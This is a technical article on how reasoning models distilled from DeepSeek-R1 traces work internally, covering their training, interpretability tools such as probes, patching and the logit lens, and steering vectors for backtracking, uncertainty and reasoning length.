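# Internal mechanisms of reasoning in language models distilled from chain-of-thought traces

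## What a distilled reasoning model is and how its internals are examined

A distilled reasoning model is a language model that learned to reason at length by imitating reasoning text from another model. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a reasoning model writes a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought or trace, before its final answer. The teacher model writes the traces, and the student model trains on them. The student before this training is called the base model. The best-studied students were trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

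### Training on a teacher's traces

The method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Take a question $x$ and a response $y$ from the teacher, trace and answer together. At each position $t$ the base model reads the question and the response so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make the teacher's actual next token more probable. The quantity it minimises is

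$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This sum does not measure whether each step follows from the one before it, and it gives the word "Wait" the same weight as the digit that determines the answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the R1 students' training dataset, which has 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Roughly 395,000 samples are mathematics, 211,000 are code and 178,000 are general requests such as writing and factual questions; the small remainder is science and logic. For the reasoning problems, the team sampled several responses per problem and kept only the correct ones. They also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. Because of this filtering, nearly every "Wait" in the mathematical data is in a trace that reached the right answer, so the students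 saw few traces in which re-checking failed to correct a wrong answer. Traces with re-checks that changed nothing could still pass the filter if the final answer was correct.

The word "teacher" is slightly loose here because the reasoning samples came from an intermediate checkpoint of R1, and many of the general samples came from DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning model. The team trained each base model on the data for two or three passes and then stopped, without applying reinforcement learning, although they expected that it would have raised performance substantially.

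The table lists each student with its base model. Qwen models come from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta, and the number in a name gives the parameter count in billions. The last column shows average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest.

| Student | Base model | AIME 2024 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 |
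| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 |

The middle column matters because any claim about what distillation changed is a comparison with the base model, and people do pick the wrong one. NVIDIA's page for the 8B student gives its base as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, but DeepSeek's own table lists plain Llama-3.1-8B. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) likewise compares the 8B, 14B and 32B students with Instruct models. That is a fair way to compare behaviour, but it mixes the effects of instruction tuning with those of training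 on the traces.

### How reinforcement learning differs

An RL-trained reasoning model learns from text that it wrote itself. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the cleanest case: Guo and colleagues took DeepSeek-V3-Base and applied reinforcement learning directly, with no example traces. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A rule-based checker rewarded a correct final answer and the use of tags around the reasoning. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scored each response against its siblings:

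$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and only the correctness reward (1 or 0) is counted, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response therefore scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct responses more likely and those in the wrong responses less likely, within limits on how far one step may move the model.

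R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 such steps. The word "wait" was nearly absent from its reflections early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek first trained R1 itself on a few thousand traces in a conversational style, then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. The thinking-aloud tone that the students inherited therefore comes partly from DeepSeek's choice about how traces should read.

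R1-Zero learned to write "wait" through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, while a student learns to write it by imitating its teacher. Papers sometimes confuse these two kinds of training. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes the 7B student as "RL-trained", whereas *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) correctly describes supervised training on R1's outputs.

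Distillation is also effective at this scale. After Guo and colleagues ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled student from the same base scored 72.6%. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) reached 61.2% by training that base on only 920 R1 traces, without removing those with wrong answers. These scores do not show whether the two kinds of training produce similar internal mechanisms.

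### What a trace looks like

Here is an invented trace, much shorter than real ones, for the question "What is the smallest positive whole number divisible by both 6 and 8?" Words in brackets stand for the tags.

> *[reasoning opens]* Okay, I need the smallest number that 6 and 8 both divide. 6 × 8 = 48, so the answer should be 48. Wait, 6 and 8 share a factor of 2, so something smaller might work. Multiples of 8 are 8, 16, 24, and 24 is 6 × 4. So it's 24. *[reasoning closes]* The smallest number that 6 and 8 both divide is 24.

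Backtracking means leaving or re-checking the current line of reasoning to try another. Sentences that backtrack often open with a hesitation word such as "Wait". Researchers often count these words in place of the behaviour, which is convenient but a bit risky. In one of the training samples that Guo and colleagues print, the trace derives a formula and continues, "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". It then goes through five steps, finds nothing wrong and carries on to the correct answer, so the solution would have been the same without the hesitation.

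Venhoff and colleagues found that students backtrack and express doubt more than ordinary instruction-tuned models do, but the invented trace shows that the reason is hard to infer from the text. Just before writing "Wait", the student might have some internal signal that 48 is doubtful, or it might tend to hesitate after any first answer. Fine-tuning might have created the mechanism responsible, or the base model might already have had it and learned only when to use it. The text also may not reflect the computation. The student could have had 24 available internally before it wrote 48, in which case the correction is more a performance of reasoning than a record of it. Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it states what produced the answer.

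### The parts of a transformer

All of these models are transformers, a design that happens to suit this kind of inspection. At every token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream. In Qwen3-14B, for instance, it is a list of 5,120 numbers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer $\ell$ as two additions, leaving out some rescaling:

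$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term is a sum over attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from that token and earlier ones, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to mix information from those positions and adds the result to the current residual stream. In the invented trace, a head at the end of "48" could retrieve the information that the question was about 6 and 8.

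The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. It expands the vector $h$ into a much larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, and projects the result back. Attention heads mostly move information between positions, while MLP layers mostly transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities of the next token. Because every layer only adds to the stream, a researcher can write the final vector as a sum of contributions and check which of them raised the logit for "Wait". The researcher can also add their own vector to the stream.

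### Four basic tools

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations $h_\ell$, the numbers inside the network at layer $\ell$. Most probes are linear: $\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$, with $W$ and $b$ fitted on labelled examples. One could collect the residual stream at every point where a student states a provisional answer, label each answer right or wrong, and test whether the probe predicts the labels on new problems. High accuracy is evidence that the activations contain this information, but it doesn't show that the student uses it. The probe may also be relying on something that only correlates with the property. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports an example of this problem in Qwen3-14B.

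The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, $W_U h_\ell$, as though the network had stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B. The correct next token, C, might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rank first at the last layer. Finding a token this way does not show that later layers rely on it, and early layers may store information in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode. The tuned lens addresses the decoding problem by fitting a small correction for each layer, but its readings still reveal more about the coming output than about the steps leading to it.

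Steering changes the model's activations instead of only reading them. During generation, the researcher adds a chosen direction $v$ to the residual stream, $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign, and compares the resulting text with the model's unsteered output. If adding the vector produces more backtracking and subtracting it produces less, the direction can cause the behaviour. This does not establish that the student normally uses that direction to decide when to backtrack, or that the researcher's label for it is right. Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusal, where researchers have found a direction that turns refusals on and off, but the model may still represent refusal in other ways that nobody has identified.

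Activation patching is more surgical. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies the activation of a single component from one run into the other, and measures how much the output moves. In the notation of Venhoff and colleagues,

$$\Delta L = L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $L$ is some measure of the output, such as the probability of "Wait", and "do" means that the experimenter sets the activation by force. For the example above, one might patch a layer's activation after "48" with its counterpart from a run in which the first answer was already correct. A large change shows that this component matters for this output on this pair of inputs. A small change proves less than one would like, because other components can compensate for the altered one. Nor does a patching result say what the component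 represents.

All four tools are hard to apply to long traces. Most methods for finding circuits, the networks of components behind a behaviour, explain why a model chose one specific token, but a re-check may run for hundreds of tokens. Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as an open difficulty. I expect this limitation is a large part of why the research concentrates on short moments, such as the token just before a hesitation word, where the tools work best.

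### Why researchers study the students

The distilled students are easier to study than DeepSeek-R1 partly because they need far less hardware. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek's example code runs it on 16 H800 graphics processors. Patching multiplies the computation, since it may require a separate run for each layer and position. The 7B student has 28 layers and takes up about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a single card. The students are also dense, meaning that every parameter is used for every token, whereas R1 sends each token through a changing subset of its network. Each student also has a public base model of identical shape, so researchers can swap parts between the two. Guo and colleagues offered the students partly as a resource for understanding how long reasoning works.

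A drawback of studying a distilled model is that it may work differently from its teacher. The student learned to reproduce R1's text, and a network can do that without reproducing the process that generated the text. A mechanism found in the 7B student is therefore a hypothesis about R1, or about any other RL-trained reasoning model, until someone tests it in that model.

By late 2026 the students are no longer leading models, but researchers still study them. The hosting company SiliconFlow marks the smallest one as deprecated in its listing, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B*. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (August 2026) and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026) both examine the 7B student.

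Hu, Lu and colleagues point to two newer projects, s1 and LIMO, which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on small, carefully chosen sets of traces. Another newer collection, OpenThoughts3, gathers traces from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model in the Qwen family. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 OpenThoughts3 samples to train a tool for analysing existing models, not to train a new student. They analysed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and QwQ-32B.

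## Extracting steering vectors for backtracking and uncertainty

Researchers find a direction for backtracking by averaging a student's activations where it backtracks and subtracting its overall average activation. Venhoff and colleagues did this for backtracking, expressed uncertainty and two other behaviours in three of the R1 students (Qwen-1.5B, Llama-8B and Qwen-14B). Other steering papers from 2025 and 2026 also subtract one average from another, but change what goes into the averages. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which tokens count as backtracking.

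### Labelling the traces

The procedure starts with 500 tasks written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in ten categories: mathematical logic, spatial reasoning, verbal logic, pattern recognition, lateral thinking, causal reasoning, probabilistic thinking, systems thinking, creative problem solving and scientific reasoning. Each student generated up to 1,000 tokens per task with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. GPT-4o then divided each trace into pieces and gave each piece one of six labels. It was prompted to split any sentence that showed more than one behaviour.

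The table gives the six definitions. The last two columns show the average share of sentences under each label, from a separate comparison on 100 of the tasks between five students and five models without reasoning training.

| Label | What the model is doing | Students (%) | Baselines (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initializing | Rephrasing the task and giving first thoughts | 7 | 9 |
| Deduction | Drawing a conclusion from its current approach and assumptions | 52 | 57 |
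| Adding knowledge | Bringing in recalled facts | 15 | 24 |
| Example testing | Trying an example or scenario against its working hypothesis | 6 | 5 |
| Uncertainty estimation | Stating how confident or unsure it is | 9 | 2 |
| Backtracking | Abandoning its current approach for another | 4 | 1 |

Students averaged 27.6 sentences per response and baselines averaged 14.4. Multiplying these lengths by each behaviour's share of sentences gives about 1.1 backtracking sentences per response for students and 0.14 for baselines, and roughly 2.5 and 0.3 for uncertainty. These two behaviours separate the groups most clearly. Students add knowledge slightly more often per response, with implied counts of 4.1 sentences against 3.5 for baselines, but it makes up a smaller share of their longer responses. Venhoff and colleagues left initializing and deduction out of the steering experiments because every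 model does both.

The students' training samples averaged more than 5,000 tokens, so on a hard problem the 1,000-token limit keeps only the opening of a trace. Re-checks of a finished answer tend to come late, so many of them would never reach GPT-4o. If the same limit applied to the 100-task comparison, the figure of 27.6 sentences also understates how much longer the students' responses are.

GPT-4o also makes labelling errors, both false positives and false negatives, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their printed examples, a card-probability problem, it labelled "Hmm, let's see." as uncertainty estimation, although the student expresses no doubt. It gave the same label to a sentence in which the student decides to divide step by step, which fits the prompt's definition of backtracking at least as well. In another example, a riddle whose answer is a map, the labelled text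 contains sentences that are not in the student's response, such as "That might be a stretch, though." One version of the paper still contains a note that the two texts do not match. Someone may have pasted in the wrong response. But if GPT-4o rewrote the trace while labelling it, the labels would not line up with the student's tokens, and the activations would come from the wrong places.

Labelling by searching for hesitation words takes less work but gives worse labels. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 541 paragraph openings in traces from the 1.5B student where words like "wait", "verify" or "alternatively" suggested reflection or a change of approach. They cut the trace just before each opening and let the student continue ten times. The behaviour never came back at 292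 of the 541 points, and it came back in eight or more of the ten runs at only 36. On average, it came back in 16.7% of runs.

By that threshold, 93.3% of the detected points are unstable, but they are not necessarily false detections. A student that backtracks at a given point only one time in six may still be backtracking properly when it does. The test does show that, just before most hesitation words, the student was not bound to hesitate. The 36 stable points also gave a better vector. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, steering with it brought accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, to 49.6%, compared with 42.6% for the vector built from all 541 points. Vectors built from random subsets of 36 points averaged 42.5%.

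Counting hesitation words is also an unreliable way to measure whether steering worked. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered Qwen3 models, which were not distilled from R1, away from doubt. Banning doubt words led the 1.7B model to do its checking in Chinese, so a count of English words would have made the ban look completely successful.

### From labelled tokens to a vector

For each labelled piece, Venhoff and colleagues collected the residual stream at the token just before it and at the tokens of the piece itself, up to ten. The token before is there to catch the decision to backtrack, and the others catch the backtracking as it happens. For a behaviour $c$ at layer $\ell$, the candidate vector is

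$$u_\ell^c = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} \bar a_\ell^c(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a_\ell(p).$$

In this difference-of-means method, $D_+$ is the set of traces with at least one piece labelled $c$, and $\bar a_\ell^c(p)$ is the average activation over those pieces in trace $p$. The set $D_-$ is the whole dataset, so the second term is the overall average.

It may look odd that the comparison set includes the backtracking itself, but this is harmless. If backtracking positions make up a fraction $f$ of the overall average, the subtraction gives $(1-f)$ times the difference between backtracking and everything else. The direction is the same and only the length shrinks. The length then drops out anyway, because the next step rescales every vector to the length of the overall mean activation:

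$$u_\ell^{c,\text{norm}} = u_\ell^c \cdot \frac{\lVert \bar a_\ell^{\text{all}} \rVert}{\lVert u_\ell^c \rVert}.$$

A difference of means captures backtracking along with anything that tends to accompany it, which can distort the vector. Backtracking sentences come later in a trace than average, occur more on hard problems, and often begin with "Wait". Vitenko built a comparison vector that controls for more of these differences. In each of 297 correct traces, it contrasts the activation at a paragraph break just before a "Wait" paragraph with the activation at a break before an ordinary paragraph at a similar point in the trace. Both activations come from the same problem, and the student has not yet written "Wait" at either break. Even so, the vector could represent little more than a prediction that "Wait" comes next.

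*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) uses the same labelling and formula as Venhoff and colleagues, but allows token positions at a fixed distance before the behaviour. It also computes vectors from the base model's activations.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the overall mean activation is $(4, 3)$, which has length 5. Two traces contain backtracking. In the first, the activation is $(3.8, 3.0)$ at the full stop before the backtracking sentence and $(3.4, 4.2)$ at "Wait", so its average is $(3.6, 3.6)$. In the second trace the average is $(3.2, 4.0)$. Then

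$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3.6, 3.6) + (3.2, 4.0)\big] - (4, 3) = (3.4, 3.8) - (4, 3) = (-0.6, 0.8).$$

This vector has length 1, so rescaling multiplies it by 5 and gives $(-3, 4)$.

Suppose the student is at a token with the average activation, $(4, 3)$, and is about to write either "Wait" or "So". Suppose also that the later layers compute the difference between the two words' logits as $(-0.2, 0.3) \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation. Here the difference is $0.1$.

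| Intervention | Activation | Logit of "Wait" minus logit of "So" | Probability of "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (4, 3) | 0.1 | 52% |
| Add the vector | (1, 7) | 1.9 | 87% |
| Subtract the vector | (7, −1) | −1.7 | 15% |

Steering works here, but the rescaled vector is five times as long as the observed difference between backtracking and average activations. Adding it rotates the activation by 45 degrees and lengthens it by about 40%, producing an activation the student may never reach on its own. A real network isn't linear over such distances, and its behaviour there may have little to do with ordinary backtracking.

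The example also shows how a single word can dominate the vector. In the first trace, the full stop before "Wait" differs from the overall mean by only $(-0.2, 0)$, while "Wait" differs by $(-0.6, 1.2)$, so the word accounts for nearly all of that trace's contribution. Using the full stop alone would have given a vector along the first axis, which is a clearly different direction.

### Choosing the layer

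The formula gives one candidate vector for each layer, and the researcher has to pick one. Attribution patching scores all the candidates with a linear estimate, in place of the many separate runs that activation patching would need. One backward pass gives the gradient of some measure $L$ of the output with respect to the activations at every layer, and the estimated effect of adding $u_\ell^c$ is

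$$\Delta L \approx (u_\ell^c)^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_\ell}.$$

If $L$ is the logit difference in the example above, the gradient is $(-0.2, 0.3)$ and the estimate is $(-3)(-0.2) + (4)(0.3) = 1.8$. This exactly matches the change from 0.1 to 1.9 because the example is linear. These vectors are long, and in a real model the estimate gets worse as the vector gets longer.

Venhoff and colleagues computed this at the token before each labelled piece, took absolute values and averaged them over all the pieces for a behaviour. They give $L$ as the KL divergence of the next-token prediction, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the reference distribution is the model's own unsteered prediction, the divergence is at its minimum when there is no steering, so its gradient there is zero and the formula would return zero at every layer. A replication therefore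 needs a different reference or a different measure, such as the log-probability of the labelled text. Because of the absolute values, a layer gets a high score if the vector disturbs the prediction, whether or not it makes backtracking more likely.

The team then chose the highest-scoring layer for each behaviour, excluding early layers where the vector mostly encodes a particular token. They identified those layers by comparing each vector with every row of the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into the vectors that enter the first layer. In Llama-8B, the early vectors resemble some token's embedding unusually closely, with a largest cosine similarity of around 0.2 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). This is modest but well above chance, since the best match among 128,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.08. The early layers of Qwen-14B did not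 have this pattern.

| Behaviour | Llama-8B (32 layers) | Qwen-1.5B (28 layers) | Qwen-14B (48 layers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backtracking | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Uncertainty estimation | 12 | 18 | 29 |
| Example testing | 12 | 15 | 29 |
| Adding knowledge | 12 | 18 | 24 |

For backtracking, this layer is about 60% of the way through the two Qwen students and under 40% of the way through the Llama student. The embedding check removes vectors that resemble a token's input embedding, but it can't rule out that a middle-layer vector represents "the last word was Wait" in some other form.

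### What steering changed

Venhoff and colleagues tested each vector on 50 tasks that they had not used to build it, adding it in one set of runs and subtracting it in another. In all three students, adding a vector generally raised the share of text showing its behaviour, and subtracting it lowered the share. The effects are easy to see in the paper's bar chart, but their precise size is unclear because the chart has no printed values and its axis and caption are inconsistent about whether the bars count sentences or tokens.

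GPT-4o both labelled the training traces and scored the steered ones. If it counts "Hmm, let's see" as uncertainty, a vector that makes the student write "Hmm" will pass the test. Testing on unseen tasks doesn't fix this, since the error is in the judge.

The test also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. The paper prints Qwen-14B's responses to the card problem, the chance of exactly two hearts when dealing three cards, with the adding-knowledge vector added and subtracted. With the vector added, the response states the make-up of a deck, names the hypergeometric distribution and sets up the correct formula, though the text breaks off in the middle of it. With the vector subtracted, the response is short and tidy, but it counts 27 cards that are not hearts instead of 39, so its method would give a probability of 9.5% rather than the correct 13.8%. By the paper's measure this run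 is a success, because the response contains less added knowledge. GPT-4o even labelled the false count as added knowledge.

The cosine similarity between the backtracking and uncertainty vectors is 0.68 in Llama-8B and 0.78 in Qwen-14B. At 0.78, adding the backtracking vector also moves the activation 78% as far along the uncertainty direction as adding the uncertainty vector would. Even backtracking and deduction, which ought to have little in common, have a similarity of 0.56 in Llama-8B and 0.70 in Qwen-14B. Venhoff and colleagues read their full set of similarities as evidence of largely distinct directions, and say the steering results show that backtracking and uncertainty are fundamentally different mechanisms, which seems too strong given this much overlap.

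Every pair of vectors in both models has a positive similarity, which is suspicious. If the overall mean were the average of the labelled pieces, the differences from it would cancel out, and some pairs would have negative similarity. The overall mean probably covers many other tokens, while the behaviour averages come from the first few tokens of each piece. Every vector would then share a component for being near the start of a sentence. Subtracting the average of the other behaviours at matching positions would remove this component.

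Venhoff and colleagues showed that the distilled models' activations contain directions that can increase or decrease behaviours such as backtracking and expressed uncertainty, which makes these directions useful for experiments. They did not test whether unprompted backtracking depends on these directions or on the model's internal confidence, which a judge cannot label from the text.

### Vectors that change reasoning length

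Several groups have used the same subtraction to make student models write longer or shorter traces. This is useful because long traces cost money, and the groups measure accuracy as well.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) report the largest savings on the R1 students in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*. For each of 50 problems, they paired the student's own wordy trace with a concise, mostly symbolic solution from GPT-4o. They ran the student on both and computed the steering vector as the average difference between its activations at the final token. They added this vector at every step of generation. GSM8K in the table is a set of grade-school word problems.

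| Student | Benchmark | Tokens, before → after | Accuracy (%), before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 3,984 → 1,543 | 88.8 → 89.0 |
| Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 1,080 → 536 | 88.6 → 88.6 |
| Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 3,554 → 2,353 | 89.2 → 89.2 |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 2,610 → 850 | 89.1 → 89.3 |

The vectors from the two benchmarks have a cosine similarity of 0.92 in Qwen-7B, and each works nearly as well on the other benchmark. But the two sides of the contrast differ in length, how much English they contain, and which model wrote them, so "more like GPT-4o's layout" describes the vector about as well as "shorter".

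Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, contrasted traces by length and got a different result. They collected traces on 1,000 GSM8K training problems and subtracted the average activation over traces shorter than 100 tokens from the average over traces longer than 1,000 tokens. They then steered every layer at once in the same three students that Venhoff and colleagues studied. Steering towards shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in all three. Steering towards longer reasoning raised Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 points and lowered Qwen-1.5B's by about 10. On the hardest MATH problems, steering towards longer reasoning did not reliably help.

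In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on the student's activations at the tag that opens the reasoning, before the student had written anything. The probe predicted how many reasoning tokens would follow, with a correlation of 0.84 between predicted and actual lengths. The researchers also computed four difference-of-means vectors, from the easiest of the five MATH difficulty levels to each of the others. These vectors had nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of around 0.99, and their magnitude increased with difficulty. Subtracting their average shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy. Adding a moderate amount raised accuracy slightly. The 7B student went from 50.4% to 55.0% on AIME 2024, a gain of between one and two problems out of 30.

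Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. An estimate of difficulty would produce the same results, since harder problems get longer traces and the vectors were derived from difficulty levels. They also found that the vector changes the logit of the tag that closes the reasoning far more than the logits of randomly chosen tokens, which partly explains how it works. Steering a student this way may mostly change how likely it is to stop, without specifically changing how much it checks.

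The papers report different effects of shortening on accuracy, but they also steer towards different things. Azizi and colleagues steer towards complete, compact solutions, while Sun and colleagues steer towards traces of under 100 tokens, which already had below-average accuracy before any steering. The effect also depends on problem difficulty. Sheng and colleagues could shorten reasoning on the easiest MATH-500 problems without losing accuracy. Vitenko found the same pattern in Qwen3-1.7B with one fixed direction, which reduced tokens by 45.8% on GSM8K with a 0.8-point drop in accuracy, and by 31.3% on MATH-500 with a drop of about 3 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by between 3 and 7 points at every model size tested. A fixed vector removes checks that would have caught a mistake along with those that wouldn't. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent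 Space* (2026) warns for similar reasons that pushing a model away from overthinking, with no target to stop at, can leave it thinking too little. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) replaces the single vector with a learned nonlinear map.

### How strong to steer, and what accuracy hides

All of these methods require choosing a steering strength, and setting it too high degrades the model's output. When Azizi and colleagues gradually increased the strength in Qwen-7B, traces first became shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, and then accuracy fell sharply. When Vitenko added a vector with the same norm as the activation, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its responses to hard problems.

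Azizi and colleagues set the strength with a formula instead of by trial. They limit how far steering may move the next-token distribution, measured by KL divergence, to $\varepsilon = 0.001$. For a small strength $\gamma$ the logits change by about $\gamma W v$, where $v$ is the vector and $W$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The KL divergence is at most a quarter of the squared length of that change. Writing $a$ for the length of $Wv$,

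$$\tfrac{1}{4}\gamma^2 a^2 \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma \le \frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{a}.$$

The full version adds a correction for curvature. In their test on Qwen-7B, the resulting value was close to the point where accuracy began to fall, which is a good sign. But the guarantee is looser than it looks, because they estimate $a$ by its median over 50 activations, so about half of all activations are more sensitive than the formula assumes. The limit also applies to each token separately, and divergences add up along a trace. Over 3,984 tokens the total could reach about 4 nats, which means the steered student would assign a typical unsteered trace roughly one fifty-fifth of its original probability. Some looseness is needed, since a student held close to its original traces could not write much shorter ones.

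Accuracy scores also depend on the token limit. Without steering, the 1.5B student scored 18.2% on MATH-500 when Zhuang and colleagues stopped it at 1,024 tokens, and 60.8% when they stopped it at 4,096. An unfinished response counts as wrong, so under a tight limit anything that shortens the trace looks like better reasoning. The best vector from Zhuang and colleagues raises the 4,096-token score to 78.4%, which is still below the 82.8% that Sheng and colleagues measured for the same student without steering, under their own settings. Most of the gain from steering probably comes from the student finishing more responses within the limit.

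Their test of different steering strengths fits this reading. With a vector built from all the detected points, accuracy at 1,024 tokens kept rising as they suppressed reflection more strongly, up to the strongest setting they tried. Strengthening reflection lowered accuracy from 18.2% to 3.8%.

Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to length. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a vector applied to late layers raised the accuracy of a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3-8B student to between 94% and 100%. Reading individual responses showed that the vector got around a problem with the answer format and did not repair any reasoning. Evaluating a steering vector therefore requires at least measuring the behaviour, measuring accuracy under a generous token limit, and reading some of the outputs.

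### A bias direction that transfers poorly

The vectors described so far control how a student writes. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (2026), Liu and Sreedhar tried to control what it concludes. They wrote 470 items in 11 categories of cognitive bias, such as ignoring base rates or judging a conjunction more likely than one of its parts. Each item has a lure, the wrong answer that the bias suggests. They trained a linear probe on activations from before the model starts to answer, then added the probe's direction continuously during generation.

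Steering along the probe's direction worked well in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the three categories where the models were most vulnerable, the share of lure answers rose steadily from 31% at a strength of +5 to 69% at −5, with no incoherent output. The same kind of intervention had almost no effect in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Liu and Sreedhar tried four layers, including the one where the probe was most accurate. At layer 31, the share of lure answers varied by only 5 percentage points over the whole range of strengths, and not in a consistent direction. A linear probe could still read the bias distinction from the distilled model's activations, so a direction that reveals information to a probe does not always work for steering.

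The Instruct model is not the student's base and may have acquired its steerable direction separately, so the comparison does not establish that distillation destroyed the mechanism. The steering may also have been too weak. Liu and Sreedhar used a direction of length 1 with fixed strengths, whereas Venhoff and colleagues scaled their vectors to the activations, and in one set of follow-up checks the intervention barely changed the student's predictions. Finally, the trace may protect the answer. Backtracking can begin with the next word, while a bias in the answer has to persist through a long stretch of reasoning in which the student can reach the right conclusion by another route. For reasons like these, Liu and Sreedhar keep their claim narrow and do not rule out that calibrated, changing or multi-layer steering would succeed where a fixed vector failed.

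## Finding out what a backtracking vector represents

A vector that makes a student write "Wait" more often may only raise the probability of that word. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues tested this explanation on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They argued instead that the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and that distillation taught the student to backtrack in response to it. Most of their tests could have produced evidence against this account, and the results of one partly contradict it.

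The vectors are again differences of means, computed from the student's traces on 300 prompts, in which GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences. The researchers scored steered text by the share of its words that are "wait" or "hmm". They checked keyword detection against GPT-4o's labels at four steering strengths. In the table, precision is the share of sentences containing a keyword that GPT-4o also labeled as backtracking, recall is the share of GPT-4o's backtracking sentences that contain a keyword, and F1 combines the two.

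| Steering strength | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 64.1 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| 8 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| 12 | 47.7 | 62.9 | 54.2 |

Under strong steering, GPT-4o labeled only about half of the keyword sentences as backtracking. Part of the disagreement arises because GPT-4o labeled some backtracking as uncertainty. When the researchers read the keyword sentences, they judged about 83% to be backtracking. The keyword measure is too rough to show exactly how large a vector's effect is, but it can show that the effect is large.

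### Activations from before the backtracking sentence

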